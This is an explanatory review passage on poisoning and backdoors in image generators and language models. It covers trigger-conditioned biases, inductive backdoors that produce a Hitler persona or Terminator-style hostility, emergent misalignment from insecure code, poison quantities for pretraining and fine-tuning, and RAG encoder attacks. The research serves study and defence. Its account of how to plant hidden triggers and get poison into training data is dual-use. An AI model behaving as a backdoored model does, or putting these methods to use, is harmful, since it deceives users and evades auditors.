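A picture of a dark-skinned doctor reading and a picture of a pale one both match the prompt "a doctor reading a book", so checking the image against the prompt does not reveal the bias. Filters that remove mismatched captions work against cruder attacks, in which the caption describes something else entirely, but the captions in these poisoned training pairs are accurate and merely omit a detail. About 78% of the pairs that Naseh and colleagues generated passed the similarity threshold that LAION-400M uses.

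An auditor can look for these backdoors by comparing proportions across a set of pictures. Suppose the auditor suspects that "doctor" and "reading" together form a trigger, and generates one picture from each of 20 prompts containing both words. At the rates in the table, about 4 pictures from the clean model would show dark skin, compared with about 16 from the poisoned one. The clean model would produce ten or more in only about one of every 800 such sets. To have an 80% chance of detecting the weaker age backdoor at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor would need about 60 pictures from each model. Without a clean model for comparison, the auditor could replace one of the suspected trigger words in each prompt and see whether the proportion changes sharply.

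It is hard to know what to compare. A thousand nouns and a thousand verbs make a million pairs, so 20 pictures for each pair would mean 20 million pictures, and someone would still have to decide which features to count. Naseh and colleagues tested a detection method, but only for a defender who already knew the trigger. They sorted the model's internal representations into two clusters, and prompts with both trigger words were split more unevenly between the clusters in the poisoned model. Some of the reported shares add up to only 71% or 77%, so it is unclear what they measure. Detectors built for classifiers also don't transfer directly to image generators. *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a survey, attributes this partly to the way image generators build a picture step by step.

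*AutoDebias* (Cai, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) automates the search for the planted feature. A model that can interpret images examines several pictures generated from one prompt and lists recurring details that the prompt did not mention. It recognised the planted feature 91.6% of the time when given ten pictures and 68.1% when given three. But people had first selected pictures that showed the feature, so the test does not measure how well the method finds an unknown trigger.

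The method also has a high threshold, acting on a feature only if the feature's share of the pictures exceeds the expected share by more than 60 percentage points. If the expected share is the clean model's rate, only the dark-skinned doctor backdoor, at 62.6 points, would exceed the threshold among the six in the table.

### Backdoors as a test of bias measures

A planted bias has one advantage for researchers, which is that they know it is there. Vice and colleagues used this to check three general measures of bias in image generators:

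- Distribution bias: count the objects in the pictures, scale the counts from 0 to 1 and measure the area under the curve of sorted counts. If a few objects dominate, the area is small and the model counts as more biased.
- Jaccard hallucination = average of 1 − |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|, where X is the set of objects in the prompt and Y the set in an automatic caption of the picture.
- Generative miss rate: how often a classifier judges that the picture does not show what the prompt asked for.

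The researchers compared three versions of each of four image generators. One version was unaltered, one showed brands such as Starbucks in response to trigger words such as "coffee", and an extreme one could show the brands even without a trigger. As expected, the area under the curve was largest for the unaltered version and smallest for the extreme one.

The measures respond well to brands but may not detect a change in the people depicted. If the prompt names a doctor and a book and the caption adds a tie, the second measure gives 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33. An unrequested tie therefore raises the score, but so would a harmless chair, and skin colour would raise it only if the caption mentioned it. The miss rate should hardly change under the word-pair attack, because the attack's pictures match their prompts.

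### Repetition on newer generators

Cai and colleagues repeated the word-pair attack with 17 planted features, including sex, race, age, hairstyles and a Nike T-shirt. Three models checked the pictures and found the planted features in 86% to 90% of them on average. Only red glasses fell below 80%, at 42% to 47%. The results are useful confirmation from a separate team, but they include no rates for an unpoisoned model. That gap matters more for sex and age than for a cyberpunk visor, which a clean model would hardly ever draw unasked. The team also attacked an old model, Stable Diffusion 2.0, and appears to have used the newer FLUX only to draw the poisoned training pictures.

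In *Tuning Just Enough*, Chen, Jeong and colleagues (2026) extended the look-alike attack to Stable Diffusion 3, a 2024 model that combines three text encoders. This design might have allowed two clean encoders to override an altered one. Replacing the whole picture did require altering all three, and it succeeded about 98% of the time. Replacing one object, such as a dog with a cat, required altering only one encoder and succeeded 100% of the time. Changing the style required two and worked almost every time, while changing an action, such as pointing to touching, succeeded at most 76% of the time even with all three altered. LoRA worked as well as fully retraining the encoders, and the weights it added were about 0.2% of the encoders' total size or less.

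Chen and colleagues obtained similar results for objects, styles and whole pictures on Stable Diffusion XL and 1.5. They also cite TWIST, an attack that used one of FLUX's two encoders to turn dogs into cats. In their own experiments, they did not try to change a person's sex, skin colour or age. Their style attack is probably the closest substitute for such a test, since it changes one attribute and leaves the rest of the scene alone, but its success does not show how reliably the method would change a person's appearance. The demographic results for word pairs come from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and XL, and neither Cai and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues extended them to a newer generator.

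## Conditional behaviour that the poisoned examples never showed

In nearly all the attacks described so far, a careful reader of the poisoned examples could have seen the behaviour they taught. The data contained the slanted answers about Joe Biden and the pictures of dark-skinned doctors. But a language model can also learn behaviour that no training example contains, by connecting the examples with information from its earlier training. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley, Cocola and colleagues, 2025) collects cases of this. An inductive backdoor is one whose trigger or behaviour never appears in the training data, so the model has to infer it.

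### A date that switches on a national slant

In the case closest to a hidden political bias, the training examples paired dates with the names of dishes. The dish was Israeli if the date fell in 2027 and came from another country otherwise. After fine-tuning, the model also slanted its answers to political questions towards Israel when the prompt gave a date in 2027, although the examples contained no politics. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, list this "pro-Israel slant" among the known side effects of narrow training data.

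Anyone who sorted the examples by year would find the trigger, but they would probably think it harmless, because a list of dishes contains no opinion. The list also doesn't determine the direction of the slant, so the model must have drawn on other text in which an interest in a country's food goes with sympathy for the country. Like the correctly labelled examples in BadFair, the dishes from other years confine the effect to the trigger, which here is a date in 2027.

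A date is a convenient trigger for a poisoner because many chat services automatically put the current date into the model's prompt. A model that passed its tests in 2026 could therefore change its answers on 1 January 2027. An auditor who thought of this could type in a future date, but would also have to ask about the right country.

### Old names for birds

In another experiment, Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird species with one of 208 names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that are no longer used. The model then answered unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century, and named the electric telegraph as a major recent invention. The effect was much weaker in open-weight models.

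In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained two small open models to adopt a nineteenth-century persona when a particular user name appeared in the prompt. They put that user name in front of 600 requests answered with outdated names from a book. Trained on these examples alone, the models showed the persona in at most 10% of answers to general questions. The researchers then added 20,000 clean examples, in which other users made the same requests and got names from the same book that are still current. With the trigger user name in the prompt, the share of nineteenth-century answers rose from 8.1% to 71.9% in Qwen3-8B and reached 77.3% in Gemma-3-4b. It stayed low with other user names.

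The clean names came from the same book, so neither the subject of birds nor the book can explain the persona. The number of poisoned examples still mattered. Gemma's rate was 7.7% when only 100 examples in a training set of the same size were poisoned.

A reader who knew some ornithology could notice that the names in the bird data were old. Clarke and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the data contained nothing a reader could notice. They instructed one copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user with the trigger name, and trained a second copy on the lists. The second copy never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists from a copy without the instruction, the second copy answered 72% of questions in German if the prompt contained the trigger name, and none otherwise. Traits pass through unrelated data like this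 only if the two models start from the same weights, so a poisoner would need to know which base model the victim uses. A poisoner using the bird names wouldn't need to know this, because the names came straight from a book.

### Ninety harmless answers

The best-known dataset in *Weird Generalization* consists of 90 questions with answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. No single answer is harmful or identifies him. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), all 90 questions asked for the answer in an unusual format, which served as the trigger, and they were mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples, so they made up about 3% of the data.

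On prompts without the trigger format, the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 identified itself as ChatGPT and behaved normally. When asked its name in the trigger format, it claimed to be Hitler in 31% of answers. On general questions in that format, 11% of its answers were harmful or hostile to people, which the researchers call "misaligned". The fine-tuning data contained neither Hitler's name nor any misaligned answers.

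Dubiński and colleagues then tried to suppress the persona. They trained ten models on the same data with an added instruction to adopt an unexpected character in role-play, so that the strange answers would have an innocent explanation. In nine of the ten, the persona almost disappeared when the instruction was absent. When both the instruction and the format were present, the model claimed to be Hitler in nearly all answers. Similar instructions had a similar effect in some models, including one that forbade unexpected characters, which whoever wrote the training data probably would not have expected. When asked to be funny in role-play, some models never claimed to be Hitler and others did so 90% of the time, although their training runs differed only in the random seed.

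### The year 1984

The biography data contained the trigger but not the behaviour, and the data in the Terminator experiment contained neither. In the first *Terminator* film, a machine travels to 1984 to kill a woman, and in the second a machine of the same kind protects her son. Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the protector's benevolent goals. When a prompt gave the year as 1984, the model adopted the killer's goals, the opposite of what it had learned from the examples.

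The model must have linked the year to hostility through what it already knew about the films. Searching the dataset for threats or the date would turn up nothing. The method is limited because it needs a story the model knows well, where one detail separates the good version of a character from the bad one. Hostility to people in general also differs from bias against a particular group.

Other experiments have measured how much a trigger can differ from the training examples and still work without the help of a famous story. *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) describes models that write insecure code when the prompt suggests that they are working alongside other AI agents. The researchers kept five kinds of clue out of training, such as messages from other agents in a log. A model trained on a broad range of other clues still wrote flawed code on 97.6% of tests with the unseen clues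 according to one automatic check, and on 66% according to another. A model trained on a narrow range did so on 18.5% according to the first check. The broad dataset was also larger, so variety may not be the only reason for the difference.

Generalisation can also be narrower than the poisoner expects. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), the trigger was a citation of a numbered section in a technical standard. The researchers expected the model to respond to any technical authority followed by a section number, because a general pattern seemed easier to store than an exact phrase. After testing 42 variants, they rejected that hypothesis in favour of a narrower one.

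### Insecure code and a switch

Experiments on emergent misalignment showed that fine-tuning on data with a narrow fault can cause general misbehaviour. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer coding requests with insecure code, without telling the user. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. They also trained a version that wrote insecure code only when a trigger was present. As Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) note in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, its broader misalignment also appeared only with the trigger.

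Dubiński and colleagues found that a model can learn to misbehave under a particular condition even if nobody plants that condition. They trained models on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations, then asked general questions with and without a cue that recalled the code. The cue was an instruction to write the answer inside a Python template. In another dataset, recipes contained a poisonous ingredient only if they also contained fish, and the cue was a mention of fishing or the sea. A third dataset consisted of insecure code that users had requested for teaching, and the cue was a similar statement of purpose. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

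| Training data | Model | No cue | With cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code | GPT-4o | Below 0.4 | 22.3 |
| 20% insecure code | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1 | 31.2 |
| 90% insecure code | GPT-4o | Below 0.4 | 25.0 |
| 90% insecure code | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1 | 43.3 |
| 20% poisonous fish recipes | GPT-4o | 0 | 1.4 to 8.7 on three questions |
| Insecure code for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near 0 | 7.1 |

The teaching data had almost no such effect on GPT-4o, where the rate with the cue was 0.3%. For the recipes, the researchers selected the three example questions from a set of eight. Still, the results for insecure code are large and held over at least three training runs for each mixture. A poisoner who contributed only faulty code could therefore create a conditional backdoor without planning a trigger, because the developer's other data was clean.

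### Does the model take on a character?

A common explanation is that training selects a character. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that a model learns to imitate many kinds of people and characters from its original training text, and that later training shifts the odds among them. Written as Bayes' rule, the idea is:

P(character | data) ∝ P(character) × Πᵢ P(exampleᵢ | character)

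Harmless facts may add up because each one is weak evidence for the same person. Suppose Hitler would give each of the 90 answers with probability 0.95 and an average person would give each with probability 0.2. One answer then favours Hitler by less than five to one, but ten independent answers favour him by nearly six million to one. The 3,000 ordinary examples fit a normal assistant, so the hypothesis that best fits all the examples is an assistant that takes on Hitler's persona when the unusual format appears.

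Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) support this view in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned two open models on answers with an evil, sycophantic or fabricating character. The evil answers caused far more misalignment than merely incorrect advice did, but the scoring counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed clear intent to harm or promoted illegal or unethical acts, so bad advice alone would score low. When the training data combined 500 malicious examples that carried a trigger with 500 benign ones that did not, each character appeared strongly only when the trigger was present. This is weaker evidence for hidden generalisation than the biography experiment provides, because the training answers displayed the character openly.

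Clarke and colleagues propose a simpler explanation for why clean data strengthens a trigger. In the poisoned examples, the task and the trigger always occur together, so either could account for the behaviour. In an invented model with two weights, the predicted strength of the behaviour on a poisoned example is 3a + b, where a is the weight on the task and b is the weight on the trigger. The task has the larger multiplier because it takes up most of the prompt. If the correct value is 1, the weights with the smallest sum of squares are a = 0.3 and b = 0.1. On an unrelated question with the trigger, the prediction is b alone, or 0.1. Clean examples of the same task have no trigger and a correct value of 0, so adding them forces a to 0. To still fit the poisoned examples, b must rise to 1, which raises the prediction on the unrelated question to 1 as well.

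Clarke and colleagues found the same effect with no characters involved, in a small network that reads handwritten digits. They labelled 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 as "7" and put a white patch on each. The network misread 9.8% of other patched digits as "7". After they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch, it misread 60.5%. The regression explains the trigger but not the content of the behaviour, since nothing in it connects an old name for a hawk with the telegraph. An explanation of the content must also include the model's prior knowledge.

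The sharpest criticism comes from Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. Before fine-tuning, they measured how close each of 822 test prompts was to the harmful training prompts in the model's internal representation. After fine-tuning, the model gave more malicious answers to the closer prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Distance made no difference when they instead told a model to act as an evil character. They also rewrote medical advice as code, and insecure code as advice, without changing the content, and found that a change of format cut misalignment by 52.5% on average.

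If the data had simply made the model malicious, the format should matter much less. However, the −0.73 comes from the best-performing layer of each network, and the automatic judge's scores correlated only 0.60 with human ratings. In three of the four datasets, the closer prompts were also more open-ended, which gives a model more room for a malicious answer. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn "conditional personas", which would fit the distance effect. But a persona that appears only on prompts close to the training data is hard to distinguish from ordinary generalisation.

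Hunter and colleagues tested the persona explanation. They trained three models on 50 demonstrations of a single trait, repeated this for 24 traits such as cooperation and spitefulness, and measured how each training run changed the other traits. If models select human-like characters, traits that go together in people should change together in the models. Correlations between human traits predicted the changes only weakly (rank correlation 0.32). The average effect of training on other traits predicted them better (0.58), and the results of the same training on the other two models predicted them best (0.71). Some side effects were counterintuitive, such as training for cooperation making the models more willing to comply with harmful requests. Hunter and colleagues call the persona model "directionally correct" but far from exhaustive. They ran each combination only once.

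The size of these effects also depends on details that theories of character don't cover. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found it brittle and sensitive to surface features of the data, such as answer length. The persona idea is useful for guessing what a dataset might do, but it can't predict how strong the effect will be or whether it will appear at all.

### What a poisoner could plan

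Some of this behaviour can be planned. The biography data is designed to point to one person, and anyone who knows the films could have thought of trying 1984. But emergent misalignment was discovered by accident, according to Li and colleagues.

A poisoner without a theory can still search by trial and error. Ye and colleagues automated this search for research purposes, with eight target behaviours that included the nineteenth-century persona, resistance to shutdown and signs of distress. Their programs generated small datasets of about 150 ordinary-looking questions and answers, fine-tuned a model of 1.7 billion parameters on each, and kept those that increased the target behaviour without looking suspicious to other models. The search produced 6,575 datasets, most of which had weak effects in absolute terms. About 72% also had the intended effect on all five other models they tried. That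 share was only 53% among the datasets whose effect three AI auditors had all failed to guess.

They then asked 21 machine-learning researchers to read examples and pick the behaviour from the list of eight. The researchers picked a behaviour that the dataset caused in 63% of 168 attempts, compared with 50% for random guesses, which is high because most datasets caused several of the behaviours. They picked the behaviour that the dataset was built to produce in 21% of attempts, compared with 12.5% by chance. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, scored 86% and 57% on the same two measures. Much of the 86% came from answering "resisting shutdown", which two-thirds of the datasets happened to cause.

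Once someone knows which behaviour to look for, its spread is easier to forecast. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers in one subject and measured the same fault in others. The two rates followed a simple relation:

Φ⁻¹(rate in the new subject) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(rate in the training subject)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, and α and β depend on the pair of subjects. The line fitted well across models, with an R² (the share of variation it explains) of at least 0.9 for all 14 pairs in the main results. For a model left out of the fit, the median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy but 0.67 for unsafe advice. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) similarly reports that misalignment mostly rises as the model fits its training data more closely, regardless of the learning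 schedule. A poisoner or an auditor could use such a line to estimate how far a known fault will spread between subjects they have already measured, but not to predict an unmeasured link, such as the effect of bird names on a model's sense of history.

The poisoner would also have little control over the result of any one training run. Some of the datasets that Ye and colleagues found did not reproduce their effect when the researchers fine-tuned on them again. An attacker who controls the training could discard failed runs and release one that worked, but a poisoner who only contributes data has to accept whatever run the developer makes.

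## Routes into the model and the amount of poison needed

How much poison an attacker needs depends on where it enters the system. Developers first pretrain a language model by training it to predict the next token in billions or trillions of tokens of text, mostly from the web. They then fine-tune it on far fewer examples. Many developers skip pretraining and start from a model that someone else has published, and some connect the finished model to a collection of documents that it searches whenever it answers a question. Different people have access to the pretraining text, the fine-tuning examples, the published model and the document collection.

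| Route | Who could use it | What they supply |
|---|---|---|
| Public web text for pretraining | Anyone who can publish a page, edit a wiki or post a comment | Text that a developer may or may not collect |
| Shared fine-tuning and preference datasets | Contributors to public datasets, and contractors who write or rate answers | Training examples |
| Downloaded models | Anyone who publishes a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights | Finished weights |
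| Document collections that a model searches | Anyone who can add documents to the collection | Text that the model reads while answering |

### The 250-document result

Earlier work on pretraining described the poison as a percentage of the data. On that assumption large models look fairly safe, because even 0.1% of a trillion tokens is a billion tokens. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the assumption in a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They planted a simple backdoor that made the model write gibberish after a trigger and write normally otherwise:

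1. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.
2. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set. Each document had the opening of an ordinary text, then the trigger, then between 400 and 900 random tokens.
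3. They trained every combination three times with different random seeds, which gave 72 models.
4. They had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results.

A rise in perplexity of more than 50 meant that the text had visibly broken down. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the rise at the end of training exceeded 200 at every model size. The attack failed with 100 documents. The backdoor appeared at about the same point in training at every model size, after the model had processed a similar number of poisoned documents.

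The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or about 1,680 each. The next table compares that fixed amount with the growing training sets and shows how many such documents would make up 0.1% of each set.

| Model | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 24,000 |
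| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

For the largest model, the attack took about one six-hundredth of the poison that the 0.1% assumption implies. If 250 documents were still enough in a training set of 10 trillion tokens, they would make up 0.0000042% of it, but this extrapolates to nearly 40 times the size of the largest training set tested. Souly and colleagues point out that a bigger collection of web text also gives a poisoner more places to put the documents.

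They suggest that large models make up for the dilution by learning from fewer examples. That can't be the whole explanation, because the result also held when they changed the amount of clean data and kept the model the same size. Another likely reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger. Doubling the clean data therefore adds almost no examples of what should follow the trigger, and does little to make the model unlearn the gibberish. A topic trigger may be different, since a larger collection of web text contains more ordinary writing about the topic.

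Souly and colleagues repeated the test with a trigger that made Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, switch from English to German. They resumed its training from the halfway point and varied the poisoning rate between 0.1% and 5%. Success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. The attack required more poisoned examples when they were packed densely into batches (the groups of examples that training processes together), perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

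The backdoors in these experiments made models produce gibberish or change language. These behaviours are easy to measure, but they aren't biases. The experiments don't show that 250 poisoned documents could make a model disparage a politician or serve one group worse than others. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more data, and they did not show that the backdoor survives the training that turns a pretrained model into a commercial chatbot.

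### Getting the documents into the data

Publishing poisoned text is easy, but it reaches the model only if the developer collects and keeps it. Developers usually download Wikipedia as a periodic snapshot, so a poisoner who edits pages just before a snapshot can get text into it even if volunteers later remove that text from the site. Carlini and colleagues (2024) estimated that at least 6.5% of English Wikipedia could be poisoned this way. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, combined that figure with Wikipedia's 4.3% share of the training data for OLMo, an open language model, and concluded that a poisoner could reach up to 0.27% of that data through Wikipedia alone.

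Comment sections are open to even more people. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimates the chance that a comment placed on a random web page ends up in a training set:

P(included) = P(the page takes comments) × P(the comment survives text extraction) × P(the page survives filtering)
= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found comments on 3.4% of them. They replaced real comments with poisoned ones in saved copies of the pages and ran the copies through the filters behind Dolma 3, an open pretraining dataset. The filters rejected most of the pages for reasons unrelated to the poison, such as being too short or not in English, and rejected poisoned comments only slightly more often than genuine ones. The researchers also found that advertisements don't work as a route,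 because archived pages don't include their text.

At a 0.13% chance per page, a poisoner would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the data, and only about 6,000 of those tried would accept comments. The true chance may be lower, since many sites block automated posting in ways that a saved page doesn't reveal, and the researchers posted nothing on real websites.

The comments also averaged only 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens, while each document used by Souly and colleagues had 1,680 tokens. Nobody has tested whether 250 short comments would have the same effect as 250 of those documents. If the effect depends on the total number of tokens, about 8,400 comments would have to survive, and the poisoner would have to try more than 6 million pages.

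Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before they train on it, but poison meant to slant a model can survive this step. In the comment study, rewriting removed the poison that produced gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of the claims meant to change a model's beliefs, because those read like ordinary statements. The study also suggests that languages with little text on the web are easier to saturate, so a slant might be easiest to plant in models for their speakers.

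### Planting beliefs and preferences in pretraining

Zhang and colleagues trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, and poisoned 0.1% of that data to change what the models preferred or believed. The poison was short conversations in which the assistant always favoured one side of a comparison, such as one printer brand over another, or gave a wrong fact, such as Mont Blanc being taller than Everest. There were 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones, each with 40 questions for training and 10 held back for testing. Any user who asked about a comparison would get the biased answer, as with a topic trigger, because the behaviour didn't depend on a special token.

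After fine-tuning, the poisoned models still consistently favoured the planted answers about both products and facts. The 0.1% poisoning rate amounted to 100 million tokens for 100 comparisons. If the tokens were divided equally, each comparison used about a million, only two to three times as many as in the 250-document result. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether fewer would have worked for the comparisons. They lowered the rate to 0.001% only for a gibberish backdoor, which was still effective.

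The comment study did vary the rate for preferences. Its researchers planted a preference for one company over a rival, using three pairs of companies, in models trained on about 40 tokens per parameter. In the name-swapping test described earlier, clean models favoured the planted company 52% to 55% of the time. The researchers reported the results by poisoning rate, but a clearer pattern appears when the results are sorted by the number of poisoned tokens, which follows from the rate and the size of the training set:

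| Poisoned tokens | Model | Poisoning rate | Rise in preference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 65 million | 0.001% | 3.0 |
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | 9.5 |
| 284,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | 11.1 |
| 520,000 | 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 11.2 |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 |
| 2.8 million | 709 million | 0.01% | 17.6 |
| 52 million | 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 19.0 |

The 65-million-parameter and 709-million-parameter models shifted almost equally after training on almost the same number of poisoned tokens, although their poisoning rates differed by a factor of ten. The same happened at about 2.7 million poisoned tokens. This is good evidence that planting a preference, like planting gibberish output, depends more on the number of poisoned tokens than on their share of the training data.

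Planting a preference appears to take more poisoned text than making a model produce gibberish. 420,000 tokens reliably produced gibberish, while a similar amount moved the preference by roughly 11 points, and it took several times as much for the effect to level off at around 20 points. The comparison is loose because one experiment measured whether text had broken down and the other measured which of two sentences was more probable. The models were also much smaller than commercial ones.

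Fine-tuning on clean data then removed most of the preference in the larger models. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, a rise of 19.0 points shrank to 2.6, which is small enough to be chance. Zhang and colleagues found a lasting effect in models up to 7 billion parameters, so size alone doesn't explain the loss. The two teams used different fine-tuning data and poison formats, and either could be responsible.

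False medical claims have produced a smaller but measurable effect. In *Medical Large Language Models Are Vulnerable to Data-Poisoning Attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of a model's training tokens with medical misinformation. In one experiment, they replaced a million of 100 billion tokens with about 2,000 anti-vaccine articles, and harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8%. The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on standard medical tests. A million tokens is again more than the 250 documents contained, and the effect was much weaker. But the researchers counted harmful statements in free text, where even a successful poisoner would not expect every answer to be false.

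None of these experiments really tests a well-documented topic, on which web text would contain a great deal of contrary evidence. Few pages compare Citroën with Renault as directly as the poisoned examples did. *Layer of Truth* (2025) comes closer, because it continued a model's pretraining on text that contradicted facts the model already had right. Training shifted probability from the true answers to the false ones in sudden steps, and concrete and common facts shifted more than specialised ones. When all the text was poisoned, a shift was visible after only about 100,000 tokens, but nobody could achieve that share on the open web.

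*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) warns against treating any one figure for the amount of poison needed as universal. It reports that a model's sensitivity to poison depends on both its size and how far training has progressed. However, its scaling curves measure how much predictions of clean text worsen when the training data contains gibberish or French text. This kind of poisoning lowers general performance, and the curves don't predict how much poison a hidden bias would need.

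### Fine-tuning and preference data

Someone who can reach the fine-tuning data needs far fewer poisoned examples, because the dataset is smaller and teaches the model directly how to answer. Such people include contributors to public datasets and outside contractors paid to write answers or choose the better of two. Zhang and colleagues consider this data harder to reach than web data, since companies often check it by hand. Souly and colleagues say that researchers have studied the feasibility of such access less.

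To test whether a fixed count also applies here, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. They combined three kinds of example:

- ordinary questions with helpful answers
- harmful questions without the trigger, which the model refuses
- harmful questions with the trigger, which the model answers

There were always as many examples of the second kind as of the third. Like the correctly labelled examples in BadFair, the refusals teach the model to misbehave only under the trigger condition. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly affected the attack. The researchers fitted this formula to the results:

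Attack success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. The exponent shrinks towards zero as β grows, so the size of the dataset soon stops mattering. According to the formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The researchers caution that other formulas would fit the same data, so these figures mainly show how little the amount of clean data affects the number of poisoned examples needed.

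They got a similar result when they used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to make GPT-3.5 Turbo switch to German. The attack passed 80% success with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. Choices that a contributor normally can't influence made more difference:

- **Learning rate.** In datasets of 1,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success fell from 90 to 20 when the researchers raised the learning rate to 16 times its lowest setting.
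- **Order of the data.** For the Llama model, the attack worked best with the poison spread evenly. Poison at the beginning was mostly ineffective, because the clean examples that followed wore the backdoor away. Poison at the end worked if there were about 100 examples, but 20 were too few.

Planting a bias does not seem to take much more poison than this. Souly and colleagues cite an experiment by Wan and colleagues (2023) in which 100 poisoned examples made a language model treat arbitrary names and phrases as negative. Yan and colleagues added a similar number to Alpaca, a few dozen slanted answers about Joe Biden. The evidence that a slant needs more poison than a fixed output therefore comes from pretraining, where other text on the subject can counteract the slant. Restricting a backdoor to one group appears harder, since BadFair used about 1,800 poisoned comments and still affected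 many people outside the target group.

Preference data is a less direct route. A dishonest rater could consistently choose the answer that favours a brand or party, without writing anything false. The amount of poison needed varies a great deal between models and subjects, so there is no count for this route comparable to 250 documents. Fu and colleagues, for example, got uneven results with Tesla, Trump and Starbucks.

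### Downloaded models

Someone who publishes a finished model controls its training, so they can use as much poisoned data as they want or alter the model without any. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* describes PoisonGPT, a demonstration in which researchers used a technique called ROME to edit the weights of GPT-J, an open model, so that it gave false information in response to certain words. They then uploaded the altered model to Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

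The risk also applies to small parts of a system. Al Mamun and colleagues taught models to refuse certain groups using LoRA add-ons, which are separate files. Struppek and colleagues altered the text encoder in an image generator, which is also a separate file. Systems that search documents have a separate component like these too.

### Documents that the model searches

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, lets a language model consult documents it was not trained on. One encoder converts every document in the collection into a list of numbers called a vector, and another does the same for the user's question. The system scores each document by how well the two vectors match:

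score(q, d) = E_q(q) · E_d(d)

Here q is the question, d is a document, and E_q and E_d are the two encoders. The system puts the few highest-scoring documents into the prompt, and the model uses them to write its answer.

Biased documents can be enough to bias a model's answers. *No Free Lunch* (2024) found that retrieved text made models more confident on questions that invite a stereotype, so they answered "I do not know" less often and gave biased answers more often. An attacker could therefore make a model less fair by supplying documents, at very low cost and without retraining. A planted document affects only the questions that retrieve it, so retrieval acts as the trigger condition.

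Bagwe, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2025), in *Your RAG is Unfair*, combined planted documents with a backdoor in the search itself. Their attack, BiasRAG, has two phases:

1. Before anyone deploys the system, the attacker trains the question encoder (E_q) to place a target group close to a social stereotype. A developer then installs the altered encoder as a ready-made component.
2. After deployment, the attacker adds documents that express the stereotype to the collection. Questions about the target group now retrieve them more easily.

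In an invented example with vectors of two numbers, the first number stands for "employment" and the second for a stereotype about laziness. A neutral document has the vector (1, 0) and a biased one has (0.6, 0.8). A clean encoder gives a question about job applicants the vector (1, 0), so the neutral document scores 1 and the biased one 0.6. If the altered encoder gives the question the vector (0.8, 0.6) when the question mentions the target group, the neutral document scores 0.8 and the biased one 0.96. For every other group, the vector stays at (1, 0) and the neutral document still ranks first.

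Bagwe and colleagues report that the attack had high success rates, that answers remained relevant and useful, and that standard fairness tests did not detect the bias. The attack is hard to carry out because the attacker must get a developer to adopt the altered encoder and must also be able to write to the document collection. However, the encoder stays in place if someone deletes the planted documents. It could also favour biased documents that the collection already contained or that other people added later.

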